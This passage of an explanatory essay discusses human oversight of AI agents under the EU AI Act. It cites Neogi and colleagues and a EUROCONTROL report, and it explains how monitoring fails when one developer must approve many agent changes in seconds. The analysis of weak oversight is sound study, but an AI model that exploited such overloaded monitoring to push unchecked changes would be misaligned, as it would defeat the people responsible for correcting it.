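Critics object that the fallback can become a duty nobody can perform. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one critic who complains that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea". Neogi and colleagues identify part of the problem as a mismatch between authority and responsibility. The agent has the authority to change the login page, but the developer is responsible for the result and so has to monitor the agent on top of any other work. A developer who has no time to do this is still responsible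 but can't fulfill that responsibility.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, takes a position between the two. It supports the Act's principles but calls them "unlikely to be enough", and adds 165 detailed requirements on matters from design to organisational readiness. It also describes the European aviation regulator's scale of AI autonomy. In the highest category, people cannot intervene at all, so safety cannot depend on a human fallback.

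Neogi and colleagues also point out that an influential early report called people poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. How well people monitor therefore depends partly on the job that designers and employers give them. The developer can reasonably be expected to take over if the agent stops cleanly, leaves an accurate record and asks before risky steps, and if the employer allows time to read. That expectation is unreasonable when the same person is responsible for dozens of agents and has a few seconds to approve each change, whatever their legal powers.
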